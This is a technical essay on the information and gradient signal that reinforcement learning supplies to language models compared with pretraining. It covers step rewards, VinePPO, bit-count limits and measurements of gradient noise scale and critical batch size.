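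This is good evidence that step labels help, but it doesn't measure how much signal they add per token. The comparison was per solution, and a solution with step labels has many labels instead of one. The scores were also used to select finished solutions, which is easier than using them to train the model that writes the solutions. Part of the advantage over final-answer checking came from solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the researchers say are probably overrepresented in that dataset.

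Step labels usually require a lot of human work, so developers often derive them from outcomes. They have the model finish a partial solution several times, and use the success rate to score the latest step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if each step's reward is the change in the chance of success, maximizing the total gives the same best behaviour as maximizing the final reward. This may not hold if the reward is the chance of success itself.

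Suppose the probability of success starts at 0.5. After each of three steps, it is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 for one solution and 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 for another, so the second ends better. If the reward for each step is the change in probability, the totals are 0.4 and 0.5, which correctly ranks the second solution higher. If the reward is the probability itself, the totals are 2.7 and 1.4, so training would favour the worse solution because it looked promising for longer.

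On-policy distillation provides feedback at an even finer level, with a teacher model scoring every token.

### Restarting rollouts midway

Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaces the value network with estimates from sampling. A language model can resume from any point in a text, so VinePPO returns to the start of each reasoning step and generates K new continuations, normally nine. The fraction that succeed is the estimated value of that point. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage.

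These estimates are noisy but, unlike a value network's, have no systematic error. *From Reasoning to Agentic (2026)*, a survey of credit assignment methods, notes that this holds only for the restarted process, because feeding the text back in can leave the model in a slightly different state from when it first wrote the text.

The measurements also support the assumption behind the 1,000-choice example. Most reasoning steps changed the chance of success little or not at all. In one of the paper's example solutions, a single step was critical, and the model always finished correctly after it.

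VinePPO generates many extra tokens that it uses only to estimate values. If a solution has ten steps of equal length, nine continuations from the start of each step add up to about 50 full rollouts. VinePPO computes no gradient from these continuations, so about 98% of the generated tokens would only make the training signal at the other 2% more accurate. A developer could reasonably report a token count for the run that includes or excludes the continuations.

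Each VinePPO training iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration for the 7-billion-weight model, and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-weight model. But VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps on the larger model and 9 times fewer on the smaller one, so it took 1.5 and 3 times less time overall. It did this with settings that the researchers had tuned for PPO. Accuracy rose when they increased K, the number of continuations, from 1 to 3 and then to 9.

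These savings over PPO are in time, and could be different if measured in tokens. In the 1,000-choice example, restarting at ten evenly spaced points with K = 9 would reduce the number of rollouts needed from about 1,000 to about 210. But with their continuations included, those 210 would use as many tokens as about 10,600 ordinary rollouts. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found higher accuracy with VinePPO than with GRPO, but they gave each method 64 training rollouts per question and did not count VinePPO's continuations among them.

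### How much harder outcome feedback has to be

REINFORCE needs about 1,000 rollouts in the example, but 20 almost always contain enough information to identify the decisive choice. One could list the 1,000 choices from each rollout next to its reward and look for a position where the choice always matches the reward or always opposes it. An irrelevant choice does this by chance with probability 2/2^N after N rollouts, so after 20 rollouts the chance that any of the 999 irrelevant choices still does is about 0.2%. The need for 1,000 rollouts therefore comes from how REINFORCE uses the rewards, and a better algorithm could learn more from the same tokens.

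Jia and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Their learner has a fixed set of n rollouts, each with only a total reward. It looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. It can then use these step rewards in any algorithm designed for step-by-step feedback. The error in the estimated performance of a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing actions, is at most

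constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes that action in that state to how often the policy that generated the data did.

Learning from step rewards also requires data in proportion to C, so the authors conclude that learning from outcome feedback is statistically no harder, up to a power of H. But for a fixed error, the bound on n grows as H³, so going from 10 steps to 1,000 multiplies the bound by a million. This is an upper limit and the data actually needed may be far less, but the theorem doesn't show that outcome feedback needs only slightly more data than step rewards on long rollouts.

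The result depends on coverage of individual states, which is hard to apply to text. A learner trained only on totals might overestimate one step by 0.3 and underestimate a later one by the same amount. If many rollouts reach the same state by different routes, the two errors can't cancel in all of them, so the learner can detect the mistake. When the state is the entire preceding text, only one route leads to each state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related training method, that C then essentially becomes a ratio for whole rollouts, which can grow exponentially with length. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the ratio for the rollout is about 21,000.

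The ratio doesn't always grow that much. In the 1,000-choice example, a policy that always makes the decisive choice correctly and leaves the others at 50% has a ratio of only 2. A small change to a pretrained model could give a similarly small ratio. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the learner can find the best fit, which may be impossible in practice for a large neural network. It doesn't establish how many rollouts GRPO needs.

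*The Deterministic Horizon (2026)* argues that a checker learning which of n steps went wrong needs about n/ln n times as many examples with only final answers as with step labels. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps, which the paper also reports measuring, and 21.7 for 100. This is consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which allows any difference up to a power of the length.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to a learner that generates its own rollouts, as language models do in reinforcement learning. With good coverage, the paper's algorithm needs a number of rollouts proportional to H³, about H times as many as a comparable algorithm with step rewards. But the paper also describes problems where the number of rollouts needed grows exponentially in d, the number of dimensions in the reward function, if the learner sees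 only outcome rewards. With step rewards, it grows with the square of d. These problems have only two steps, so a single final reward may not be enough even when rollouts are short.

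## Counting the bits each kind of training can supply

In the task with one decisive choice among 1,000, REINFORCE needed about 1,000 rollouts, although 20 contained enough information to find that choice. Counting information gives a limit that applies to every algorithm. Information is measured in bits. A learner that gave an outcome probability p gains −log₂ p bits when it sees that outcome, so an outcome with probability 1/2 supplies 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,000 supplies about 10.

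In a 2016 lecture, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, likened intelligence to a cake, with prediction of unlabelled data as the bulk, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He said that a reward supplies a few bits for some samples, while predicting something like the next frames of a video can supply millions of bits per sample.

### A constant number of bits per rollout

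*LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines, applies the idea to language models. It argues that supervised learning supplies a number of bits roughly proportional to the number of tokens. In policy-gradient training, the model learns through the advantage, which supplies a constant number of bits per rollout, however long the rollout is. With thousands of tokens per rollout, reinforcement learning supplies about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning.

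One of the company's runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Schulman used this count to explain why low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small added set, works well for reinforcement learning.

Toby Ord estimates how many bits both kinds of training supply in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits if the model gives every token equal probability, and about 11 bits once it accounts for how common each token is. Context then makes the next token fairly predictable, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

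For reinforcement learning, he starts from DeepSeek's reasoning models, which used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in one version and 23,000 in a later one. One verdict for more than 10,000 tokens supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses a million tokens per rollout, which gives less than 0.000001 bits per token. Dividing 3 bits by these figures gives a k of at least 30,000 for the mathematics problems and 3 million for the software tasks.

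Ord checks the 3 bits against the size of GPT-4. He assumes the model has about 10¹² weights at 30 bits each, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That is 3 bits of storage per token. The close match surprises him, but it is weak support because developers often round a finished model's weights to 8 or even 4 bits with little loss of quality. At 4 bits per weight, the same calculation gives 0.4 bits per token.

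### How the pass rate changes the count

A verdict supplies a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time, as Ord notes. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast that often covers AI, built his own calculation around this point. He considers a one-token answer with pass rate p. Supervised learning supplies −log₂ p bits, the surprise of seeing the right answer. Reinforcement learning supplies at most

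−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is the average surprise of the verdict, or its entropy.

| Pass rate | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

The top row is for an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, where supervised learning supplies about 92,000 times as much information as reinforcement learning. Patel concludes from the bottom row that reinforcement learning supplies more information at pass rates above 50%.

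That conclusion is wrong, because the two formulas measure different things. The supervised figure is the surprisal of one known answer, to which the model gave probability 0.9. The other figure averages over success and failure, and most of it comes from the 10% of samples that fail, which count for 3.3 bits each. A failure carries that much information only if the pass rate is all that is known, but in training the sampled answer is known too. The model gave any wrong answer a probability of 0.1 or less of being correct, so the verdict that it is wrong supplies at most 0.15 bits.

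For a fair comparison, both figures should be averages. Suppose the model is calibrated, so that a token it gives a probability of 0.30 is correct 30% of the time. For the four tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, seeing the correct token supplies 1.65 bits on average, while sampling a token and learning whether it is correct supplies 0.87 bits. If there are only two options, at 0.9 and 0.1, both methods supply 0.47 bits, because learning that one option is wrong reveals that the other is right.

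At any pass rate, the correct answer contains at least as much information as a verdict, because anyone who has the answer can work out the verdict on every attempt. The exception is a problem with several correct answers. One working program doesn't show whether a different program also works, so a verdict on the second program can add information.

Correcting the error strengthens Patel's main point that reinforcement learning supplies very little information until the model is already fairly good. In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) use a related quantity to measure how hard a task is: the information that the total reward carries about the policy's parameters. This quantity is zero if every setting of the parameters fails.

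Patel also argues that each tenfold gain in pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, so the favourable range of pass rates is only a tiny slice of training. This argument is less secure, because scaling laws mostly describe the loss, and for a model that usually succeeds, the error rate is a more natural measure of progress than the pass rate. Raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% hardly changes it, but each step cuts errors tenfold. The range in which verdicts compare well with answers is much wider when measured by error rate.

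### Proving the one-bit limit

Schulman's claim started a debate among machine learning researchers on social media. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that collects their objections, proves the limit for a simple case. The problem has one correct answer, S. The model writes a rollout τ that ends in an answer, and the reward r is 1 if that answer is S and 0 otherwise. Training computes an update g from the rollout and the reward. Then

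I(g; S) ≤ I((τ, r); S) = I(r; S | τ) ≤ H(r | τ) ≤ 1

Here I(g; S) is the information that the update contains about the correct answer. It can't exceed the information in the rollout and reward together, because the update is computed from them and computation can't add information about the answer. The model generated the rollout without access to the correct answer, so given the model's weights, all the new information comes from the reward. A reward with two possible values has an entropy, H, of at most one bit.

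Several rollouts on the same problem supply less than one bit each, because at most one final answer is correct. A group with M different final answers has only M + 1 possible patterns of rewards, so it supplies at most log₂(M + 1) bits. For a group of 16 rollouts, that is at most 4.1 bits. The Thinking Machines run used 32 rollouts on each of 10,000 problems, so this limit lowers its ceiling from 320,000 bits to about 50,000. The true figure can be far lower. If 1,000 answers are equally likely, 16 different guesses supply 0.18 bits in total.

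*Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) summarizes a more formal treatment by Yingru Li. When every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, Li's limit is log₂(B) bits per rollout, where Lu defines B as the batch size. A batch of 512 rollouts would allow 9 bits per rollout, but a right-or-wrong reward has a tighter limit of one bit. Lu calls the bottleneck structural, meaning that neither more weights nor more compute can remove it.

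If each token has its own advantage, Li's limit rises to H(r), the entropy of the whole sequence of rewards. This helps only if the intermediate rewards add information. If 9,999 rewards are always zero and the last is 0 or 1, H(r) is still at most one bit. PPO's value network learned its estimates from earlier rewards, so it can assign credit to tokens more sensibly, but it adds no information from outside.

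The proof assumes that the rollout contains no information about the correct answer, which is false if the model can search the web or run code. Suppose the model looks up a date, repeats it in its answer and gets a reward of 1. The update makes the model more likely to write that date, so it can carry information about the date as well as the reward. Much of this information may never reach the weights, because the update may mainly train the model to copy from search results. Still, most of Ord's million-token tasks involve such tools, so his one bit per rollout isn't a strict limit for them. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) takes a broader view, in which data efficiency depends on what information an agent seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains.

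### Available information and learned information

Ord warns that his figures are maximums and that a model may learn much less. REINFORCE, for example, falls far short of the maximum in the task with one decisive choice. Any of the 1,000 positions could be decisive and either letter could be the right one, so there are 2,000 possible rules. Identifying the correct rule takes log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. REINFORCE's 1,000 rollouts supply up to one bit each, or 1,000 bits in total, so it uses only about 1% of the available information.

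*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, an informal blog post, reports a small experiment on the same question. A small neural network had to memorize one number between 1 and N. Depending on the setup, it saw the number, got a right-or-wrong reward for its guess, or got a reward based on how close the guess was. The table gives the number of episodes it needed.

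| N | Saw the number | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward for closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 7,004 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | more than 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | more than 10,000 |

The post takes this to confirm that an answer supplies log₂ N bits and a verdict one bit. But for N = 100, that predicts a ratio of 6.6, and the measured ratio is about 65. Patel's point about pass rates explains most of the difference. A random guess among 100 numbers is right 1% of the time, so its verdict supplies only 0.08 bits. At that rate, collecting 6.6 bits takes about 82 episodes. The same calculation gives 7 episodes for N = 10 and about 430 for N = 500, which are somewhat below the measured numbers but roughly the right size.

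The results for the closeness reward are harder to reconcile with bit counting. If the reward reveals the exact distance, a learner that guessed 1 first would know the target immediately. Of the two rewards, this one had the higher ceiling and by far the worse results. The post attributes this to the network settling for partial credit. Poor tuning could also be responsible, and only 3 of 120 runs converged in a version of the experiment with language models. Even so, a reward with more bits does not necessarily make a model learn faster.

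The gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning probably remains when we count only what models learn. Ord compares the ceiling for reinforcement learning with a very low estimate for pretraining. For rollouts of a million tokens, the ceiling is one bit per million tokens. A model that learned at that rate from 10¹³ tokens of text would end up with only 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. That is the size of one long novel as a plain text file, and large language models clearly know more. For rollouts of 10,000 tokens, the corresponding threshold is 125 megabytes, or about a hundred novels. This is still modest for a model with a trillion weights, so pretraining probably teaches more per token there too.

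### Information that is not about the task

A stronger objection is that much of the information in text isn't worth having. Ord's own example is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The model's loss on that wording counts towards the 3 bits per token, even if learning it wouldn't help the model predict other text.

Someone who has watched 1,000 tosses of a roughly fair coin still gains one bit from the next toss, but only about 0.0007 bits of that is information about the coin's bias. The rest is about how that toss landed. Late in pretraining, some unknown share of the 3 bits per token is likewise specific to that one token. It adds to the loss and to the noise in the gradient without giving the model anything it can use elsewhere.

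Ahmad Beirami, one of the researchers whose objections *sft v rl* collects, points out that if a random rollout succeeds with probability α, a correct worked example supplies log₂(1/α) bits about what counts as correct, whatever its length. When 10% of the model's own rollouts would be correct, a correct solution supplies 3.3 bits about correctness, even if it has 1,000 tokens and the model was unsure of most of them. The rest of its information is about which of the many correct solutions the author happened to write.

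In one of the two tasks with 1,000 choices, only one choice is decisive. A demonstration contains 1,000 bits, but only one concerns the task, because the demonstration rules out half of the 2,000 possible rules. A rollout with its verdict also supplies one bit, so k is 1. In the other task, every choice counts. If the learner starts out not knowing the right letter at any position, all 1,000 bits of a perfect demonstration are about the task. The reward is the fraction of right choices, which has 1,001 possible values. Most rollouts score close to one half, so the reward supplies only about 6 bits and k is roughly 170. Ord's figures don't reflect this difference, because he counts all the information in text, whether or not it bears on the task.

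### Rare successes

Rishabh Agarwal objects that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming one that the model finds one time in ten. He is right that the rare success supplies more information, about 20 bits compared with 3.3. But the model has to generate about a million rollouts to find it, and almost all the others fail, which was nearly certain in advance and so supplies very little information. The average is about 0.00002 bits per rollout.

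An expert who writes the solution down supplies the same 20 bits in one example. But as *sft v rl* points out, supervised fine-tuning gets no more information per rollout than reinforcement learning if the developer finds the examples by filtering the model's own rollouts for successes.

Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful rollouts has no advantage in bits over reinforcement learning. The model wrote the tokens itself, so any surprise in them comes from its own random sampling, and the only information from outside is which rollouts succeeded. This answers a puzzle in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which observes that such fine-tuning generally does worse than reinforcement learning and argues that counting bits per token would predict the opposite, since fine-tuning has a loss at every token.

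### Richer rewards

Susan Zhang points out that the limit of one bit per rollout comes from right-or-wrong rewards, which reinforcement learning doesn't have to use. With a right-or-wrong score for every token, the limit is T bits for a rollout of T tokens. *sft v rl* gives an example that reaches this limit. The target is a random string of 0s and 1s, and the model is told at each position whether its output matched.

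Most practical rewards supply few bits. If a developer runs ten tests on a program and uses the number passed as the reward, the reward has eleven possible values and supplies at most 3.5 bits. A separate result for each test could supply up to 10 bits, but usually supplies less because programs that pass one test tend to pass others. Over a rollout of 10,000 tokens, even 10 bits is only 0.001 bits per token.

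Ord considers a reward stored as a 32-bit number, which could in theory supply up to 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Adding digits to the reward is easy, but they are useful only if the grader can distinguish that many levels of quality. Approaching one bit per token requires a source of judgement about individual tokens, such as the teacher model in on-policy distillation.

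### One reward and a very long gradient

Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora debated whether the size of the gradient matters. The reward is a single number, but it multiplies a gradient with an entry for every trainable weight, often billions of them, so it may seem that the update must contain more than one bit.

The update contains no more information about the correct answer than the verdict does. The developer could compute the gradient of the rollout's log-probability before checking the answer, because that gradient depends only on the model and the tokens it generated. In the simple case of the proof, the verdict then determines only whether training moves the weights along this gradient or against it, and how far.

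The number of bits in the reward does not limit how much the model changes. One bit is enough to choose between two updates, and both can be large. A right-or-wrong verdict can raise or lower the probability of 10,000 tokens at once, and it can also change the model's predictions on many other texts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

### What a bit count can replace

Steven Byrnes guesses that reinforcement learning might use half the compute and supply 0.01% of the information, which corresponds to a k of about 10,000. A figure like this is a meaningful estimate of how much outside information each kind of training makes available, and it is better than a token count for judging how many new facts a run could have taught the model. A million right-or-wrong verdicts contain at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Without outside material in the rollouts, those verdicts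 can't teach a model the contents of an encyclopedia it has never read.

A system can become more skilled without receiving more outside information. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play Go at a superhuman level from the rules and games against itself. The rules fit on a page, and they determine who has won any finished game. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could therefore have deduced every result without playing. AlphaZero couldn't do this, so it learned a great deal from games that added no outside information beyond the rules. Mathematics problems are similar, because the correct answer already follows from the question.

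Ord suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds despite supplying little information because it trains narrow abilities in great depth. He expects the shortage of information to limit breadth, with fewer gains in areas that developers did not train on. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also accepts that reinforcement learning supplies few bits, but argues that they are aimed precisely at the task.

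A bit count is least suited to judging how much of what a model learned from human text survives reinforcement learning. It limits how much information training can add, but not how much it can erase. Setting every weight to zero would erase everything the model had learned without using any information from a reward. If reinforcement learning supplies 0.01% of the information in a model's training, what the model learned from human text may be almost intact or badly damaged, and only measurements of its weights and behaviour can show which.

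## Measurements of gradient noise

Counting bits gives an upper limit on how much a model could learn from training. Researchers can also measure the gradients and work out how many tokens are needed to find a reliable update direction.

The 1,000 or so rollouts that REINFORCE needed in the task with one decisive choice, to bring the noise down to the size of the signal, are that task's gradient noise scale. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, define a simple version of it as

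noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the true gradient, the average over every example the model could see, and |G| is its length. The numerator, tr(Σ), is the variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all the weights. Averaging the gradients of a batch of B examples divides this variance by B, so the variance of the average equals |G|² when B is the noise scale. In the 1,000-choice task, tr(Σ) is 999 × 0.25² and |G|² is 0.25², so the noise scale is 999 rollouts.

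Multiplying every gradient by the same number leaves the noise scale unchanged. *SocialRL* (2026) compares PPO and GRPO by the inverse of the noise scale, and points out that GRPO's division by the standard deviation therefore doesn't affect the comparison. A larger learning rate, which makes each step bigger, can't compensate for a noisy gradient either.

If the developer uses the best step size for each batch size, the expected improvement from one update is roughly

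improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + noise scale / B)

With a batch one tenth of the noise scale, an update achieves 9% of the maximum, and doubling the batch nearly doubles that. With a batch ten times the noise scale, an update achieves 91%, and doubling the batch adds only 4 percentage points.

The critical batch size marks the same turning point, but researchers find it by comparing whole training runs. Suppose that reaching some loss takes at least 1,000 updates, however large the batch, and at least 10 million tokens, however small the batch. The critical batch size is 10 million divided by 1,000, or 10,000 tokens. McCandlish and colleagues found that most training runs fit the curve

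(updates / minimum updates − 1) × (tokens / minimum tokens − 1) = 1

so training with batches of 10,000 tokens would take 2,000 updates and 20 million tokens, twice the minimum of each.

### Estimating the noise from two batch sizes

Computing G exactly would require a pass over all possible data, but estimating its squared length takes less computation. Noise adds tr(Σ)/B on average to the squared length of a batch gradient, giving |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. Measurements at two batch sizes B therefore give two equations for the two unknowns, |G|² and tr(Σ).

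Suppose the average squared length of the gradient estimate is 5.0 with batches of 1,000 tokens and 1.5 with batches of 8,000. The difference of 3.5 must equal tr(Σ) × (1/1,000 − 1/8,000), so tr(Σ) is 4,000. Subtracting 4,000/8,000 from 1.5 leaves 1.0 for |G|². The noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is therefore 4,000 tokens.

Large training runs provide both batch sizes with almost no extra computation. Each processor computes a gradient for its share of the batch, and the system then averages these gradients, so a developer can record the gradient lengths before and after averaging. A single measurement is unreliable because |G|² is often a small difference between two large numbers. McCandlish and colleagues therefore average both quantities over many updates before dividing.

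### Language models and games in 2018

McCandlish and colleagues applied the method to image recognition, language modelling and game playing. Their language model was a one-layer LSTM, an older type of network. The game-playing agents learned by policy gradients, some on Atari games and some on Dota 2, a two-team battle game.

| Task | Unit | Noise scale, early | Noise scale, average | Critical batch size, average |
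|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | tokens | 1,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Seven Atari games | frames | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 | 400–8,000 |
| Dota, one against one | frames | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota, five against five | frames | 100,000 | 24,000,000 | over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

The researchers had expected more noise in complex reinforcement learning tasks, because the environment is random and credit assignment adds variance, and the Dota result fits this expectation. Dividing Dota's 24 million frames by 150,000 tokens would make one text token equivalent to 160 frames. But the same division for Atari makes one frame equivalent to at least seven text tokens, so these results don't give a general conversion rate between reinforcement learning and language modelling.

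The units are also a problem because the formula assumes independent examples, and neither frames from one game nor tokens from one document are independent. A frame is one observation of a game, and consecutive frames can be nearly identical. The lack of independence seemed to matter little for text. When McCandlish and colleagues varied the number and length of their text sequences, the noise scale depended mostly on the total number of tokens, but their standard sequences had only 20 tokens.

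### Why noise grows during pretraining

In the table, the language model's average noise scale is 150 times its early value. The noise scale grows because the average gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the variation between examples stays about the same.

Suppose a context has two possible next tokens, each occurring half the time, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.40. The push on the first token's logit is +0.60 when that token occurs and −0.40 when the other does. The average push is +0.10 and the variance is 0.25, so the noise scale for this logit is 0.25/0.10², or 25 tokens. Once the model's probability reaches 0.49, the average push is only +0.01 but the variance is still 0.25, so the noise scale is 2,500 tokens and correcting the remaining error takes far more text.

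In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size at many points in the pretraining of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. At each point, they trained several copies of the model on 2 billion more tokens, each with a different batch size. They took the critical batch size to be the largest one that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches.

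The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The curves were similar for the models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The researchers then trained a 1-billion-weight model with a batch that started at 1,024 documents and doubled twice, after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. After a final training stage, this model had a loss of 2.543, compared with 2.549 for a run that kept the smaller batch, and used 43% fewer updates.

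Merrill and colleagues also estimated the noise scale from batches of 1 and 64 documents. It was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size, and for the larger model it didn't clearly follow the same trend. The researchers conclude that the noise scale is not a reliable substitute for the critical batch size. The derivation of the noise scale assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction, but language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately.

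*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) published a larger set of noise scales, from 433 training runs, including language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. In well-tuned language runs, the noise scale ended between 500,000 and 1 million tokens. It depended mainly on the loss a model had reached and hardly at all on the model's size. The noise scale was again below the critical batch size, but this time not by orders of magnitude.

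Aach and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to definitions. They define the critical batch size as the one at which training needs 20% more data, while McCandlish and colleagues define it as the one at which training needs twice as much. On the 2018 curve, the data requirement rises by 20% at one fifth of the batch size at which it doubles. Merrill and colleagues look for the largest batch from which the loss recovers, which Aach and colleagues consider closer to a maximum stable batch size.

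The learning rate also affects the measured noise scale. For one GPT model, Aach and colleagues found that the noise scale varied by nearly a factor of ten when they multiplied the learning rate by 8 and 16. In the 2018 experiments, it rose 16-fold when the researchers cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, and returned to about its old value when they restored the settings. With small steps, the weights settle into a narrow region where the average gradient is small. Noise scales are therefore comparable only between well-tuned runs.

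### Gradients from rollouts

*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured the gradients of individual responses from Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote 128 responses to one mathematics question. The paper computed a gradient for each response, without dividing by length, and took its squared distance from the average of all 128 gradients. For the attention weights of the last layer, this squared distance grew roughly in proportion to response length. The same pattern appeared for two more questions and for weights in a middle layer. The theory predicts this pattern when the gradient contributions from different positions are uncorrelated.

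If the average gradient stays the same, doubling the rollout length doubles the noise scale in rollouts. Each rollout also has twice as many tokens, so the noise scale in tokens quadruples. It is about 1 million tokens in the 1,000-choice task and would be about 4 million with 2,000 choices if still only one mattered. The average gradient may also change with length, for example if longer reasoning contains more decisions that affect the answer. A noise scale in tokens can therefore describe pretraining fairly well, but it means little for reinforcement learning without the rollout length.

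The measurements by He and colleagues give the numerator of the noise scale but not the denominator. The average of 128 gradients still contains 1/128 of the noise variance, so if the noise scale is in the thousands of rollouts, that average is nearly all noise. The measurements also leave out the variation between questions, because all 128 responses answer the same one.

Their results show that the noise depends on how the developer combines rollouts of different lengths. Suppose one rollout has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, both have the same expected gradient, and their variance is proportional to length. Adding their gradients with equal weight then gives 2.8 times as much variance relative to the squared signal as weighting each by the inverse of its length. GRPO applies inverse-length weighting by dividing by length. This gives noisier rollouts less influence but doesn't improve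 the signal-to-noise ratio within a rollout.

The assumption of equal average gradients is doubtful, because long rollouts may contain different lessons from short ones. When He and colleagues trained on mathematics, a milder weighting, by length to the power −0.75, did slightly better than full inverse weighting. It scored 51.7% against 50.6% with a 3-billion-weight model, and 59.2% against 59.0% with a 7-billion-weight one. He and colleagues suggest that the longer responses were more informative.

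### The largest useful batch in GRPO

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of batch size over whole training runs in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion per token, on 4,853 mathematics problems. Each update used between 64 and 4,096 problems, with a group of 8 responses to each problem. They raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and measured how many responses it took to reach 77% on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

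| Problems per update | Responses per update | Updates to reach 77% | Responses to reach 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 200 | 102,400 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 |

The learning curves were about the same for a given total number of responses at batch sizes up to 8,192 responses per update. At 16,384, the model needed 1.6 times as many responses. That ratio is imprecise because the run took only 12 updates and had already reached 79.6% at the evaluation the researchers used. Without the learning-rate adjustment, doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 responses raised the number needed by 67%.

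Li and colleagues also compared 8 and 16 responses per problem while keeping the total number of responses per update fixed. The learning curves were similar, so the total number of responses mattered more than the number of problems. In separate PPO runs with a different model, the curves matched up to 2,048 responses per update and diverged at 4,096.

These counts include only the responses that entered an update. The researchers removed problems that the model always or never solved, favoured those with estimated pass rates near 50%, and discarded groups with uniform results. A less selective set of problems would have produced noisier gradients. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that when successes are rare, as on hard problems, GRPO must estimate their contribution from very few rollouts, often just one.

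In the formula for a group's gradient, the signal and the variance are both proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The noise scale is the variance divided by the squared signal, so it is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). If the rollouts are otherwise similar, the noise scale is about 25 times as large at a pass rate of 1% as at 50%.

Li and colleagues recorded the length of the gradient but didn't calculate a noise scale. As the batch grew from 512 to 8,192 responses, the length fell almost in proportion to 1/√B, as it would for pure noise. From 16,384 to 32,768 responses, it fell to 82% of its previous value, whereas pure noise would have fallen to 71%. Putting the 82% figure into the equations for two batch sizes gives a noise scale of about 30,000 responses.

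This estimate is rough because the lengths are medians from separate runs with different learning rates. The same calculation for the PPO runs gives about 1,200 responses, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that their gradients behaved almost like pure noise at smaller batches up to 2,048.

### Measuring both on the same model

None of these studies measures next-token prediction and reinforcement learning on the same language model with the same method. McCandlish and colleagues used one method for both, but on different networks and tasks. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) calculates a signal-to-noise ratio for GRPO from 8 rollouts per problem, but it uses gradients with respect to logits instead of weights and doesn't measure next-token prediction. Eight rollouts are also very few, because the average of eight independent gradients with no signal would still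 have a squared length of about one eighth of the noise variance.

Comparing results across studies gives contradictory values for k, the number of rollout tokens that carry as much signal as one text token. Suppose the responses in the GRPO runs averaged 5,000 tokens. The estimated noise scale of 30,000 responses is 150 million tokens, which is 150 to 300 times the noise scale at the end of the *OpenGNS* language runs. But the largest batch that did no visible harm was between 8,192 and 16,384 responses, or 41 to 82 million tokens. That is only about 2 to 5 times the 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues found for OLMo with a similar criterion. The models, data and stages of training all differ, so neither range is a good estimate of k.

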